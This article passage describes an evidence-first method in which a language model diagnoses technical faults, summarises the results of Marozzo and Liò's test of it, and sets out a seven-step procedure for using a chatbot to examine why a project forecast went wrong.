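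A language model first interviews the user, asking one question at a time, and proposes a diagnosis. Separately, it lists possible causes and adjusts their weights as it goes through the answers. Before considering each answer, it names something that would count against the leading cause. When two explanations remain, it looks for a question whose answer would favor one over the other. For example, if a pump sometimes fails to start, the model may ask whether the motor hums or stays silent. A hum would count against the theory that the motor has no power, but would not prove that a particular part had failed. The model can replace the interview's diagnosis only if it cites an observation that supports the change.

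Marozzo and Liò used 100 electrical, hydraulic and mechanical problems from online forums. A second model played the user without access to the solution. An automatic grader scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the reported cause.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 67.3 |
| Consider alternatives and ask questions | 72.8 |
| Full evidence-first method | 79.2 |
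| Full method without the challenges to the leading explanation | 74.0 |
| Full method without the later follow-up questions | 75.0 |

The results support challenging the first explanation, but not listing as many explanations as possible. A method that listed an average of 21 possible causes scored only 61.5. The evidence-first method listed nine. The best cause on its list would have scored 89.2 on average, so the method sometimes listed a better explanation than the one it chose.

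A user's wrong theory could still mislead the method. When Marozzo and Liò added a misleading guess to ten of the problems, the method adopted it in two, and its average score fell from 80 to 76. They did not run this test on the other methods. In the main comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash investigated the problems, played the user and graded the answers. But the method also did better than the alternative that asked questions when GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 investigated the problems instead.

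A person is harder to diagnose than a pump because nobody can replace a suspected bias, as they could a suspected part, to see whether the problem goes away. People may also be unable to observe what influenced them, as the students who overlooked their deadline showed. Asking about the written record is therefore safer than asking what the planner was feeling.

### A procedure for the late project

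Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure below. Each step ends with the evidence for it.

1. Collect the plan, emails and notes from before the forecast, and list the facts known that day. Leave out anything learned later. This step is reasoned, with indirect support from Bui's tests on models' own work.

2. List the last ten similar projects, including those that finished on time. Set aside every second one and don't show these to the chatbot. This step is reasoned.

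3. Start a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off. Describe the forecaster as "a planner", and leave out the late finish and any theory about it. Researchers have tested hiding the user's identity in disputes. Hiding the outcome is reasoned from the experiment in which physicians read the same case with two endings.

4. Ask whether 80% was reasonable given these facts. Say that "yes" and "not enough evidence" are acceptable answers, and ask for the exact passage behind any criticism. Check that the passage exists and supports the point. Nakayashiki tested a "no change needed" option, but only together with a neutral instruction. The rest is reasoned.

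5. If the chatbot finds an error, ask for at least two explanations and a fact that would count against each. Look for those facts in the records. Marozzo and Liò tested this approach on technical faults. Using it on people's reasoning is an extension.

6. Ask what each explanation predicts about the projects set aside in step 2. If the planner leaves out other people's work, the delays should be in inspections and deliveries. If the planner underestimates their own work, the delays should be there instead. Check that each prediction really follows from its explanation, and write it down before opening the records. Researchers have tested prediction in arithmetic, but applying it to projects is reasoned.

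7. Compare the predictions with the records. If neither explanation does better, keep both open. If one does, treat it as a suspicion, since five projects are too few to establish a lasting tendency. Before the next project starts, write down the forecast, the reasons for it and where the delays should occur if the suspicion is right. This step is reasoned.
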